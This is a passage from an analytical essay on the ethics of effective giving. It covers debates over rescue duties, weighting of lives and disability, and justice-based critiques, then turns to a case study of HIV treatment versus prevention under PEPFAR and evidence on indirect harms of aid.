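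Pummer rejects the inference because it relies on a principle that sounds obvious but sometimes fails: if the choice is only between a permissible option and a wrong one, one should take the permissible one. The principle holds for someone who isn't going to say anything kind, who should say nothing rather than something nasty. It fails in another of his cases, where one button saves a hundred children and a second saves the same hundred and also one more child's foot. Pressing either drops the person who presses it into red-hot coals. She may refuse to press anything, and it would be wrong to press the first button and needlessly let a child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to say that, if she won't press the better button, she ought to let the hundred children die.

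Pummer therefore says that a bystander who isn't going to save both children has a conditional permission to save one. He may still do nothing, but he doesn't have to. So a donor who learns of a better charity has a reason to give to that one instead, but this is never a reason to keep the money.

McMahan agrees that saving only one child is wrong, but his explanation depends on when the bystander makes the sacrifice. Once the bystander has given up his arms for one child, he can save the other without further sacrifice, and everyone has a duty to rescue someone when it requires no sacrifice. McMahan borrows an example from Shelly Kagan, in which someone runs into a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird, but can carry out only one. She had no duty to go in. Once inside, she has already taken the risk and must save the child, even if she went in for the bird.

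McMahan denies that ordinary giving works the same way. His example is Leona Helmsley, an American who died in 2007 and left most of a fortune of between $3 billion and $8 billion to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. In Horton's case, saving only one child lets the other die without benefiting anyone. If Helmsley had given to people instead, the dogs would have gone without, so either choice would have left somebody worse off. Giving to people would also have been a further sacrifice for her, because she cared about dogs.

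Other philosophers doubt that judgements about such rescues establish a conditional duty about charity. Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, argues that the duty doesn't follow even for people who share those judgements. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, questions how far a conditional duty lets effective altruists avoid saying how much people must give. After Pummer developed his view in a book, Sinclair doubted, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, that Pummer had avoided controversial moral theory as he had hoped.

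These doubts carry less weight against a government or a large foundation than against a private donor. An aid agency's officials give up nothing of their own when they choose the better programme, and taxpayers have already paid. The officials are in a position close to that of the woman inside the burning building. McMahan himself holds that when nobody has a claim to a resource, the default is to use it to do the most good, perhaps with some priority for those who are worst off. Taxpayers may have wanted their money spent on a particular purpose, and an agency can owe it to them to respect that, but some programmes that serve that purpose will still help more people than others.

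### Whether the numbers count

This argument assumes that it is better to save two people than one, which the philosopher John Taurek denied in 1977. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) describes the kind of choice he had in mind. Alan, Bob and Christine will each die without medicine, and each would lose thirty-odd years of good life. Alan needs the whole supply, while Bob and Christine could survive by sharing it. Taurek would have tossed a coin, because Bob and Christine would each lose a life but no one would suffer a loss twice as large as Alan's. He thought an even chance shows equal concern for all three.

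Taurek's view rules out net benefit entirely, because net benefit is a sum across people. A funder who followed Taurek would toss a coin between a programme that saves a hundred people and one that saves a thousand others.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon replied that the extra person must affect the decision. If only Alan and Bob needed the medicine, their claims would balance and a coin toss would be fair. Adding Christine on Bob's side should tip the balance, because otherwise the funder would be choosing as if she weren't there. Doggett argues that this reply fails, and Taurek's defenders can say that a coin toss takes account of Christine by giving her an even chance of living.

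A better reply is based on people's prospects before anyone knows who will need what. Under a rule of saving the larger number, each of the three has a two-in-three chance of surviving, compared with one in two under the coin toss, so all of them have reason to want the rule. Taurek accepted a similar argument for a publicly funded rescue boat, whose captain he thought should follow a policy that would have suited everyone who paid for it. The reply works well for malaria, because parents don't know whose child will fall dangerously ill, but badly for a choice between helping a blind American and helping Africans with trachoma, because they already know which programme would help them.

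Even someone convinced by Taurek should object to some waste. If a charity could buy the same nets at half the price, it could protect all the children it protects now and an equal number of others. Nobody would lose, so we can judge the cheaper nets better without adding up gains and losses across different people.

### Priority for the worst off

Another objection is that numbers count, but some people's gains matter more. In 2016 Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, said that his charity could not follow effective altruism in everything because doing so would exclude people who most need help. A given sum might put only a few children through school in South Sudan, where the barriers are high, but working only in places like Bangladesh, where school is cheap, would abandon the South Sudanese children.

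Chappell replies that the funder will abandon someone whatever it does. If the money would educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without schooling. He thinks Goldring's reasoning treats groups as if they mattered more than the individuals in them.

That answer works well against a charity that wants to help a few people in every country, but less well against someone who favours the South Sudanese children because each of them is worse off. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and a funder can include this in its estimate by giving such benefits more weight. In Chappell's example, each South Sudanese child's schooling would have to count more than ten times as much as a Bangladeshi child's to change the decision. A modest weight is enough when a programme is closer to the funding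 bar. A programme that scores 4x would miss GiveWell's bar of 6x, but would clear it at 8x if its recipients were so badly off that their gains counted double.

A funder can give extra weight to benefits for the worst off and still compare programs by cost-effectiveness. But a rule that the worst off always come first, however little the funder can do for them, would have the funder spend everything on tiny improvements for a few people. Hardly anyone accepts that, but anyone who wants to give the worst off some priority must then choose how much extra weight to give them, which is a moral choice that data can't settle.

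### Disability and the value of a life-year

Measures of healthy life raise a separate worry about fairness, because they can make saving a disabled person look less valuable than saving someone else. Ord calculates the DALYs lost by a person who is deaf for the last ten years of life and dies five years early. With deafness weighted at 33.3%, the loss is 5 + (10 × 33.3%), or 8.33 DALYs.

Suppose a treatment would prevent the early death but not cure the deafness. The person would live 15 years with deafness, a loss of 5 DALYs, so the treatment averts 3.33. The same treatment for a hearing person who would otherwise die five years early averts 5. Both patients would lose five years of life without treatment, but treating the hearing patient counts for 50% more. Critics call this discrimination, because the funder uses a disadvantage the deaf patient already has as a reason to save someone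 else first.

Ord argued that disagreements about disability weights matter little when programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten or more, because reasonable changes to the weights rarely shift a DALY estimate by more than a factor of two. This answers the worry that the weights are inaccurate, but not the objection that a patient gets lower priority because he is deaf, since a perfectly accurate weight would have the same effect.

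Funders can fix this by counting every year of life saved in full, whatever the person's health. GiveWell's weights for preventing a death already have this effect, because they vary with age but not with disability. But a funder that refuses to discriminate must accept that its total no longer measures outcomes alone. Suppose each year of a deaf person's life counts as one full year, and curing deafness adds a third of a year to each. Saving a deaf person and curing their deafness then scores 1.33 per year, while saving a hearing person scores 1, even though one hearing person is alive at the end either way.

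The refusal can either change what counts as a benefit or limit how a funder may use the total. It seldom affects bed nets or vaccines, which go to whole populations, but it matters more when a funder compares diseases. A patient saved by HIV drugs still has HIV, so a measure that gives less weight to years lived with the disease would rank saving him below saving someone from malaria.

### Identified people and statistical lives

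In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the pull people feel to save an identifiable person from death, almost regardless of cost. If rescuing a trapped miner cost $1 million, the same money spent on fighting malaria would save 200 children at $5,000 a life. Those are statistical lives, which a funder expects to save in a population without knowing whose they are. Most people would rescue the miner, and many would be appalled at anyone who compared the costs before deciding.

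The obvious reply is that statistical lives also belong to particular children, with names and parents, even though nobody can say in advance which of them would have died. In his book *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer imagines someone with $6,000 who could either save one person in front of her for $6,000 or save two people through a malaria charity for $3,000 each. He argues that she must save the two. In his view, distance and salience make no moral difference, and neither does the fact that other people could also give to the charity.

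One defence of the rule of rescue is that we should compare people's claims one at a time. The miner faces almost certain death, while the malaria medicine in GiveWell's Nigerian example lowers each child's risk of dying by about one in 500, so no single child has as strong a claim. But this reasoning always puts rescue ahead of prevention, which may have left the miner himself worse off. Before the accident, every miner would have been safer if the $1 million had gone into tunnel supports, provided the supports prevented more than one death.

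Without a limit on cost, the rule of rescue would override net benefit whenever an identifiable person was in danger. It makes more sense as a limited duty. Chappell suggests that people could first meet their special obligations, so long as these are not too demanding, and then do as much good as possible with what remains. He is discussing local injustice, but the same approach could apply to nearby emergencies. A foundation choosing between malaria programmes a continent away is not faced with a particular person in danger, so the duty gives it little reason to choose a programme other than the most cost-effective one.

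### Justice and institutions

Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, raises the broadest objection. She argues in part that effective altruists' ways of measuring suit simple programmes with quick results and miss coordinated efforts to change the institutions that keep people poor, so their funding helps keep those institutions in place. Her main evidence comes from animal charities. Of the eight farmed-animal organisations that one evaluator rated highly in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two worked for structural change. This shows a tendency, but it doesn't show that the structural campaigns would have done more good or that the same pattern holds in aid.

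Chappell answers that if the evidence suggests working for institutional change does more good in expectation than, say, preventing malaria, effective altruists should fund that work, and if it doesn't, the critic has no grounds for calling institutional change the better choice. A bias towards measurable results is a mistake by effective altruists' own standard, and they can correct it by accepting rougher kinds of evidence, including history.

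This is difficult to correct in practice. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, broadly sympathise with the movement but argue that its ways of assessing charities depend on the often false assumption that benefits rise smoothly as a programme grows. A campaign for land reform may achieve nothing until it is large enough to win, so the effect of an extra $1,000 is a poor guide to the value of the whole campaign. A funder can estimate that value instead, but must still guess the chance of success, which is far harder to estimate than the price of a bed net.

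Up to this point the objection would only change what a funder counts and how. Crary expects funders to answer by making such changes, and says this doesn't go far enough. She denies that there is a neutral point of view from which anyone could add up all the values at stake and say which action does the "most good". On her view, benevolence is one moral end among others, such as giving people what they are owed. When someone rightly puts what is owed ahead of welfare, it is a mistake to say that the result was morally worse. If Crary is right, a funder cannot correct its measure of net benefit by adding justice to it, because the two cannot be measured on a single scale.

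Chappell replies that nobody has shown why the harms of racism, for example, should be impossible to estimate when people are willing to estimate how bad human extinction would be. Crisp and Pummer (2020) offer another way to answer the charge by describing a possible movement for "Effective Justice", which would look for the most effective ways to promote justice, much as effective altruism looks for the best ways to help people. Someone who cares more about justice than welfare would still have reason to find out which campaigns do the most for justice.

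Crary would object to measuring even justice by causal effects. But she accepts that it is often right to act for other people's welfare, and once a health ministry has rightly decided to prevent blindness, her view is consistent with preferring to prevent it in 200 people rather than one. Her objection matters most when a funder must choose between unlike things, such as an eye clinic and a campaign for the rights of farm workers.

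## HIV treatment in Africa: a test of cost-effectiveness advice

In Ord's comparison of ways to fight HIV, drugs for people who already had the virus did far less good per dollar than preventing new infections. Health economists had been telling donors much the same since 2002. The United States paid for the drugs anyway, and millions of people are alive because it did. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison between a cost-effectiveness ranking and what happened afterwards.

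### Prevention first

Without treatment, HIV slowly destroys the immune system, and most infected people die of AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus without removing it, so patients have to take them for life. In 2002 about 28 million Africans had the virus. Donors had promised the new Global Fund, which pools money to fight the disease, only about a fifth of what prevention and treatment would cost in one year.

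In May 2002 The Lancet published two papers on how to spend such limited sums. Creese, Floyd and colleagues (2002), in *Cost-effectiveness of HIV/AIDS interventions in Africa*, reviewed 24 studies and calculated what 31 kinds of programme cost per DALY averted. Making blood transfusions safer cost as little as $1 per DALY, as did giving condoms to high-risk groups while treating their other sexually transmitted infections. Drugs that stop mothers from infecting their babies cost under $75. Antiretroviral treatment for adults cost several hundred dollars.

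Marseille, Hofmann and Kahn (2002), in *HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa*, drew a starker comparison between prevention and treatment. (HAART, highly active antiretroviral therapy, was the standard three-drug combination.) According to UCSF (2002), the university where Marseille and Kahn worked, they put treatment at $350 per DALY, using the lowest price at which the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a year's drugs to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). They left out the cost of clinics, staff and tests, and assumed that patients never missed a dose, which made treatment look cheaper than it was. Six prevention programmes still averted a DALY for $12.50 on average, so prevention was 28 times as cost-effective by their estimate. They concluded that most new money should go to prevention, and that donors should fund treatment mainly in demonstration projects.

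Marseille knew that this conclusion depended on the size of the budget. Prevention and a good deal of treatment together would cost about $10 billion a year, roughly a dime a day from each American. Marseille argued that governments had to choose between prevention and treatment until they found that money.

The economist Emily Oster reached a similar conclusion by studying why HIV had spread so fast in Africa. In *Sexually Transmitted Infections, Sexual Behavior, and the HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, Oster (2005) argued that the reason was probably that many people had other, untreated sexually transmitted infections, which make HIV easier to pass on. She estimated that treating them would prevent about one in four HIV infections, at $3.67 per year of life saved. In Forbes that year, she called it humane to pay for AIDS drugs in Africa, but wrote that "the same dollars spent on prevention would save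 more lives". Her claim was that a fixed sum would do more good elsewhere, not that the patients' lives were worth less than the drugs.

### What happened instead

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to treat two million people in Africa and the Caribbean. This became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR. *Scale-Up of HIV Antiretroviral Therapy and Estimation of Averted Infections* describes PEPFAR's first patient, a 34-year-old Ugandan man who began treatment in April 2004 with almost none of the immune cells that HIV attacks. At 53 he was still on treatment, with the virus suppressed. The US aid freeze interrupted PEPFAR's services in 2025, but the programme now supports treatment for 20.6 million people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program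 have cost more lives*.

Meanwhile the drugs became far cheaper. According to *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Justin Sandefur, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a year's supply cost about $100,000 around 1993, $20,000 in 1997, as little as $300 in 2003 and $150 by 2006. *Making Markets for Merit Goods* (Kapstein and Busby 2011) attributes the fall to competition from generic manufacturers and the lower prices that drug companies charged poor countries. Most of the struggle for lower prices came before PEPFAR, which switched to generics only in 2006, though the promise of its large orders helped later on.

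Treatment also turned out to prevent infections. *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention* (Kahn, Marseille and colleagues, 2011), a review that two of the three 2002 researchers helped write, cites observational studies in which people on treatment were about 92% less likely to infect their partners. It also cites a randomised trial of couples in which only one partner had HIV. Transmission was 96% lower when that partner started treatment immediately rather than waiting, and the trial stopped four years early.

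### How many deaths PEPFAR prevented

PEPFAR reports saving 26 million lives, a figure that KFF, a health policy organisation, repeats in its fact sheet. The figure covers only deaths from HIV. Other researchers have looked for an effect on deaths from all causes, partly because records of HIV deaths are unreliable.

Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief*, compared 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in death rates in the second group from the change in the first. Death rates in the two groups fell in parallel before 2004, then fell faster in the PEPFAR countries. The researchers attribute to PEPFAR a 10% to 21% drop in the death rate by 2018. The drop was larger, 17% to 27%, in the 30 countries that received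 the most money per person, which makes it more likely that PEPFAR was the cause.

An earlier study had also found lower adult mortality in the countries PEPFAR concentrated on between 2004 and 2008, but another team disagreed. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* repeated the analysis and cautiously supported the original finding, but could not explain why the two teams had reached different results.

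*The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* (Crown, Stenoien and colleagues, November 2026) gave a much larger estimate of 84.58 million deaths averted from 2004 to 2022, using the difference-in-differences method on the 30 countries with the closest PEPFAR involvement. That is probably far too high. It implies that without PEPFAR, the death rate in these countries would have been about 13.1 per 1,000 in 2019, higher than the 12.5 recorded in 2003, even though child deaths from many other causes were falling. The comparison countries also had much lower birth rates and longer life expectancy. As their populations aged, their death rates would have tended to rise for reasons unrelated to HIV, and the method would count the resulting difference as deaths averted by PEPFAR.

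The safer figure to use is therefore 26 million, although it comes from the programme itself. Crown and colleagues put PEPFAR's total spending at more than $120 billion, or about $4,600 per life saved. GiveWell expects to pay a similar amount to save a child's life today. However, the PEPFAR figure leaves out what other donors and African governments paid for some of the same treatment. Treating HIV was clearly not a waste of money, but it is harder to establish whether it was the best use of the money.

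### Prices, infections and scale

In *How Economists got Africa's AIDS Epidemic Wrong*, an earlier version of his essay, Sandefur argues that the economists' mistake was to treat prices and the aid budget as fixed. Officials from UNAIDS, the World Bank and the World Health Organization had warned about prices at the time. Their letter to The Lancet, *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic* (2002), pointed out that the ratio of 28 to 1 had been more than 200 to 1 two years earlier and would keep falling. Buying more drugs might speed up the fall by attracting more manufacturers.

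The full size of the effect on transmission was harder to foresee, because the results of the randomised trial came out only in 2011. An invented example shows how much the two errors mattered. A funder can spend $1 million on drugs or on a programme that prevents infections at $700 each, which is within the range that Kahn and colleagues give for male circumcision. They estimate that each infection prevented averts about seven DALYs, so prevention costs $100 per DALY and $1 million averts 10,000 DALYs. Suppose also that ten untreated patients infect one other person a year, and that treatment cuts this by 92%. A year of treatment then averts one DALY for the patient and 0.64 DALYs for other people.

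| What the funder assumes about treatment | DALYs averted by treatment | DALYs averted by prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs cost $350 a year, and only the patient benefits | 2,900 | 10,000 |
| Drugs cost $150 a year, and only the patient benefits | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| Drugs cost $150 a year, and treatment also prevents infections | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The ranking reverses only when the funder counts both the lower price and the prevented infections. If the funder counted only the patient's benefit, the price would have to fall below $100 a year to reverse it.

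The reversal disappears when the funder counts the full cost of treatment. In 2011, Kahn and colleagues put this at about $600 a year, including staff and tests, although the drugs could cost as little as $169. At $600 a year, spending $1 million on treatment averts 2,700 DALYs, while the prevention programmes that Marseille, Hofmann and Kahn had in mind would avert 80,000. To match them, a year of treatment would have to cost about $21.

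Prices also fell for alternatives to HIV treatment. In *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?*, some of Sandefur's colleagues replied that buyers had since pushed down the price of pneumococcal vaccines by 43% and of hepatitis C treatment by 90%. If a large programme can lower the price of what it buys, an analyst should allow for that in every option. Nobody had done so before Bush decided to fund HIV treatment, so in the colleagues' view "the world just got lucky".

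Sandefur has a better case against the estimates for prevention. Oster had relied on a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, where better treatment of other sexually transmitted infections reduced new HIV infections by 40%. According to a 2019 review that Sandefur cites, it was the only one of nine such trials to succeed. Two of the six programmes in the 2002 comparison also treated sexually transmitted infections. Mead Over, an economist who advised PEPFAR, has suggested that the trials missed real benefits because researchers had to give the control groups prevention advice too. Even if so, that would not justify relying on the one trial that succeeded. The case for making blood safer and for protecting babies from infection did not depend on these trials.

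Donors also could not have kept buying prevention at $12.50 per DALY. At that price, $15 billion would have averted 1.2 billion DALYs, or about 170 million infections at seven DALYs each, but only 40 million people in the world had HIV in 2005. Once cheap programmes have reached everyone they can protect, a donor with billions to spend has to compare treatment with the remaining prevention, which costs more. The 2002 advice partly allowed for this, since it recommended expanding treatment once prevention covered most of the population.

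### The fixed budget

Sandefur also objects that the money for PEPFAR would not otherwise have gone to prevention. US foreign aid had stayed near $20 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, for half a century. By the end of Bush's presidency it was about $35 billion, although spending on rebuilding Iraq accounted for some of the rise. Bush's staff had asked for health targets first and worked out the cost afterwards. People involved in the planning later said that seeing dying patients recover on the drugs had helped persuade the White House. Sympathy for identifiable people might not have raised money for preventing infections.

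If Congress would pay for treatment or nothing, even the 2002 figures favour treatment, since 2,900 DALYs for $1 million is better than none. Treatment can still be the better choice when prevention has some chance of being funded. Replying to readers of *How economists got Africa's AIDS epidemic wrong* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandefur suggested, as an illustration, a 10% chance that Congress would have funded a rival health programme and a 25% chance that it would have worked on a large scale. The combined 2.5% chance of success reduces the expected benefit of the best prevention package from 80,000 DALYs to 2,000, which is less than treatment's 2,900. Prevention needed about a 3.6% chance of success to match treatment.

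His colleagues answer that PEPFAR was not entirely new money. Bush described $10 billion of the $15 billion as new, which leaves $5 billion that might have paid for something else. If the whole $15 billion had bought treatment at $350 per DALY, it would have averted about 43 million DALYs. The displaced $5 billion would have had to avert DALYs at $117 or less each to match that. Many of the prevention programmes in the 2002 papers cost less than that per DALY, but some of the displaced money would surely have gone to less cost-effective ones.

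The colleagues also doubt that PEPFAR was the only proposal that could have increased the aid budget. Malaria control and childhood vaccines were feasible too, and if analysts recommend only what politicians want, nobody learns what the politicians are giving up. But an analyst can publish a cost-effectiveness ranking and still advise accepting money that is available only for treatment.

### Wrong guide or wrong inputs

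Most of the errors were in the inputs, and better cost-effectiveness analysis would have corrected them. An estimate of expected net benefit should account for falling prices, infections prevented by treatment, weak evidence for some prevention programmes and the chance of winning new money. Sandefur sees no need to abandon cost-effectiveness or utilitarianism. The economists' mistake about the budget was to assume that money not spent on treatment would go to the best alternative, when much of it might not have gone to aid at all.

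The right advice therefore depended on who was asking. An African health ministry with a fixed budget in 2002 would have saved more lives by making blood transfusions safe and preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies before paying for treatment, as the economists recommended. Someone advising Congress on whether to create PEPFAR should have supported it, provided that most of the money was new.

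Spending $15 billion on prevention might have saved more lives, since nobody tried it. But the prevention that Congress was willing to fund was different from the economists' package. Some of PEPFAR's early prevention money went to campaigns for abstinence and fidelity. One review that Sandefur cites found that these campaigns had little effect on behaviour and left out life-saving information.

The officials who wrote to The Lancet in 2002 also held that decisions about treatment must involve humanitarian considerations as well as cost-effectiveness. PEPFAR's success doesn't support the stronger view that a dying patient has a claim to treatment even if the same money would save more people through prevention, because the evidence of that success is the number of lives it saved.

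## How aid can cause harm, and how much

A count of lives saved, like PEPFAR's, leaves out people the programme harms indirectly, such as the patients of a nurse who leaves a public clinic to work for a charity. Cost-effectiveness estimates tend to account for this harm by deducting a few percent. Economists have tried to measure it directly, and have mostly studied four kinds: aid groups hiring workers away from public services, armed groups attacking aid projects, gifts to some households hurting their neighbours, and governments neglecting their citizens because foreign donors pay for services.

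### Workers who leave public jobs

Aid groups often pay far more than governments in poor countries can. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) cites figures from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a new civil servant earned about $78 a month while the United Nations paid janitors and other low-skilled staff $1,164.

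In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019), the philosopher Larry Temkin worries about the jobs that local workers leave to join aid groups. An aid group hires the best engineers, nurses and managers it can find and can truthfully tell its donors how much good they do, but the donors don't hear about the hospital that lost its nurses. Some recruits take work far below their training, as drivers or clerks. If the group later closes its office, they may emigrate rather than go back to their old salaries, although emigrants also send money home. A cost-effectiveness estimate that credits the group with everything its staff achieve gets the counterfactual wrong, because it should subtract what they would have achieved in their old jobs.

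Deserranno and colleagues tested this worry in rural Uganda. The government had recently recruited unpaid volunteers to visit pregnant women and families with young children, hand out basic medicines and refer sick people to clinics. A large international charity, which the researchers don't name, offered the same service through workers who also sold household goods such as soap and earned about $19 a month from the sales. In June 2010 the charity entered 66 villages that one of the researchers had picked at random from 127. Before then, 73 of the 127 villages had one government volunteer and the rest had none.

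By December 2012 the charity had a worker in nearly every village it had entered. In villages that already had a volunteer, it hired that person about half the time.

| Before the charity came | Whom the charity hired | Change in share of households receiving care | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No volunteer | A new worker | +33 points | −84 |
| One volunteer | The volunteer | −24 points | +64 |
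| One volunteer | A second person | +7 points | −39 |

The charity entered randomly chosen villages, so the first row is a sound estimate of a causal effect. The charity chose whom to hire, however, so the other two rows may partly reflect differences between the villages, though the researchers adjusted for those they could measure.

Volunteers who switched to the charity did less good there than they had before, probably because selling soap earned money and visiting babies didn't. The charity's workers spent an estimated three to five hours a week on free health care, whereas volunteers in similar places spent about ten. The volunteers who applied to switch were also more likely than the others to say that earning money mattered most to them in a job.

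The charity still did good overall. Thirty of the 66 villages it entered had no volunteer. If it hired the volunteer in half of the other 36, and each village had a similar number of births, its arrival would have prevented an average of about 31 infant deaths per 1,000 births across all 66 villages. In the 36 that already had a volunteer, it would have caused about 12 additional deaths per 1,000 births. A funder who saw only the overall average would not know that more babies had died in about 18 villages because the charity came.

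These estimated effects are probably too large. A fall of 84 deaths per 1,000 from a starting rate of 117 is a 72% drop, whereas a review of visits before and after birth in rural Africa found a 34% drop. With only a few dozen villages of each type, chance can change such estimates a lot.

Villages without a volunteer were also harmed, as the probability that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by about 5 percentage points, from 89%. The researchers had no data on teachers, but they suspect that some were working for the charity instead of teaching.

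*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), the later published version of the study, distinguishes places by their supply of skilled workers. Charities take the government's workers where few people have the skills, but add to them where more people do. A charity could refuse to hire anyone who already works for the state, but in some villages nobody else may be suitable. In another part of Uganda, 29% of the government volunteers who applied to the same charity had no competitor.

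### Violence around aid projects

Aid can make fighting worse in two ways. It gives armed groups something to seize, and it gives rebels a reason to attack if a successful project would make the government more popular.

In 2003 the Philippines began KALAHI-CIDSS, a programme funded with $180 million from the World Bank. Villagers met to choose small infrastructure projects, and each municipality received about $6,000 per village to build them. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) used regression discontinuity to compare municipalities that had just qualified with those that had just missed the cut-off. The two groups should have differed only in eligibility, and they had suffered almost the same number of casualties in the year before preparations began.

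During the programme, the municipalities that had just qualified suffered 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month, compared with a sample average of 0.08. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme led to 470 to 720 extra casualties in three years. Most of them came in the six months before any money arrived, when officials were explaining the scheme and towns could still drop out. Insurgents started most of the fighting, and government forces suffered most of the losses. Criminal gangs without political aims fought no more than before. This pattern suggests sabotage more than looting, and the published version of *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) also proposes sabotage as an explanation.

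At GiveWell's benchmark of 0.003 units of value per dollar, $180 million does 540,000 units of good. If every casualty was a death, and each death counts for 100 units (between GiveWell's weights for a five-year-old and a forty-year-old), the violence cancelled 47,000 to 72,000 of those units, or 9% to 13%. That is two or three times the 4% GiveWell deducts from the value of malaria medicine for drug resistance. A loss of this size would push a project that was just above a funding bar below it, but not one that exceeded the bar by 50%.

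The evidence is mixed. Other researchers used newspaper reports to study the same Philippine programme and found that it reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts, though the newspapers covered far fewer incidents than the army records Crost and colleagues used. In Iraq, increases in American reconstruction spending led to fewer insurgent attacks. Crost and colleagues think this may be because the US Army's projects were small and came with troops, so insurgents had little time to plan against them. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) quotes Felter as saying the lesson is to plan for such consequences, not to stop aid.

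Food aid has a worse reputation, which rests largely on one statistical result. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian tested whether American wheat aid caused wars. The United States may send food to places already at war, so they relied on changes in American harvests instead of simply comparing countries. After a good harvest the United States ships more wheat, especially to its regular recipients. If conflict then rises more in those countries than in others, the wheat is probably the cause. *The Perils of Panel IV Estimation* (Christian and Barrett, 2021) summarises the result as a 0.3 percentage point increase in conflict for each additional 1,000 tonnes of food aid.

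The method treats each harvest as a separate experiment, but Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, showed that the harvests followed a trend. Over the 36 years of data, American wheat production rose and then fell, as did food aid and conflict in poor countries. Anything else that rose and fell over the same period would also make food aid appear to cause war. They demonstrated this by replacing the harvests with worldwide sales of music cassettes, which gave a larger and more precise effect than wheat had in a simple version of the model. They also generated 1,000 random series that drifted from year to year and had nothing to do with food or war. On average, these also gave the false result that food aid causes conflict.

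Christian and Barrett say food aid may still cause conflict, but they removed the reason for believing that it does. Few studies can settle the question. A review they cite found 9,413 relevant studies of aid and violence, but only 19 had a plausible way of telling cause from coincidence, and most of those covered only one country each.

### Neighbours and local markets

Aid to some families can hurt their neighbours: if a village suddenly has more money but no more food, prices rise for everyone, including people who received nothing. Cash transfers are the obvious case to study, and researchers have run large trials of GiveDirectly's programme in Kenya.

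The first results, from Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, were worrying. Three years after the transfers, recipients still owned more than similar families elsewhere, but their neighbours who had received nothing were spending less than families in villages with no transfers. The comparison was weak because the researchers had not surveyed the villages without transfers beforehand, so they couldn't check that the two groups had started out alike.

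A much bigger trial by Dennis Egger, Haushofer and colleagues found the opposite. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in villages chosen at random from a group of 653. The money amounted to roughly 15% of the area's economy, which could easily have pushed up prices, but they rose by only about 0.1%. Recipients spent much of the money locally, businesses earned more, and families that received nothing increased their spending by about as much as recipients did. Each dollar given raised local incomes by about $2.50.

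This is better evidence than the earlier trial, because the researchers designed it to measure effects on other people. But it comes from one part of Kenya, where shops and traders could meet the extra demand. In the Philippines, a randomised trial of the government's cash programme found that it raised the price of fresh foods such as eggs, and that more young children in families that did not qualify were stunted as a result, mainly in remote villages. A funder therefore has reason to count benefits to neighbours in western Kenya, but to allow for possible harm to them in remote places.

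Free goods can also harm neighbours by displacing local sales. Someone who expects a free bed net won't buy one, so a shop that sold nets may stop stocking them, leaving families who miss the free distribution with nowhere to buy one. GiveWell has discussed this possibility, but the harm would be small where few people bought nets before the distribution.

### The tie between a state and its citizens

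The economist Angus Deaton thinks the worst damage from aid is political. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he argued that aid "compromises institutions, it contaminates local politics, and it undermines democracy". In his view, countries develop when governments respond to their citizens' needs, and large amounts of aid weaken governments' incentive to do so.

Temkin describes how aid could lead governments to serve their people less well. A corrupt government can live off aid by charging licence fees, demanding bribes and making charities hire its supporters. An honest but lazy one can leave hospitals and schools to the charities, then blame them for whatever is missing. Aid can also make governments less dependent on taxes. People who pay taxes expect something in return, and may stop paying or throw the government out if they get nothing. A government with foreign money, like one with oil,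 needs less tax from its people and so has less to fear from them. It listens to its donors instead, and the donors' priorities may differ from the citizens', even when the donors mean well.

Some economists draw a paradox from this: aid cannot help where governments are bad, and countries with good governments don't need it.

Deaton's main evidence is that countries which received a lot of aid have not clearly done better than others. This comparison is weak evidence because donors send the most aid to the poorest countries, so aid can look useless or harmful even when it helps. *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) cites a review for the Center for Global Development which concluded that aid generally raises growth a little and that sceptics are now a minority among researchers. MacAskill thinks anyone who distrusts such statistics should be agnostic, because there are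 only about 80 countries to compare and aid is too small a part of most economies for its effect on growth to stand out.

Deserranno and colleagues cite two studies, one in Ghana and one of Chinese aid in Africa, that found governments moved their own resources away from places that had received projects, and that conditions there got worse. This fits Deaton's claim that governments leave work to outsiders. It doesn't show that they became less answerable to voters overall, because the money may have gone to people elsewhere. On his broader claim, Sam Jones and Finn Tarp compared aid with measures of political institutions across many countries in 2016 and found a small positive effect, chiefly from aid meant to improve government. Their study has some of the same weaknesses as the research on growth, but its result doesn't support his claim.

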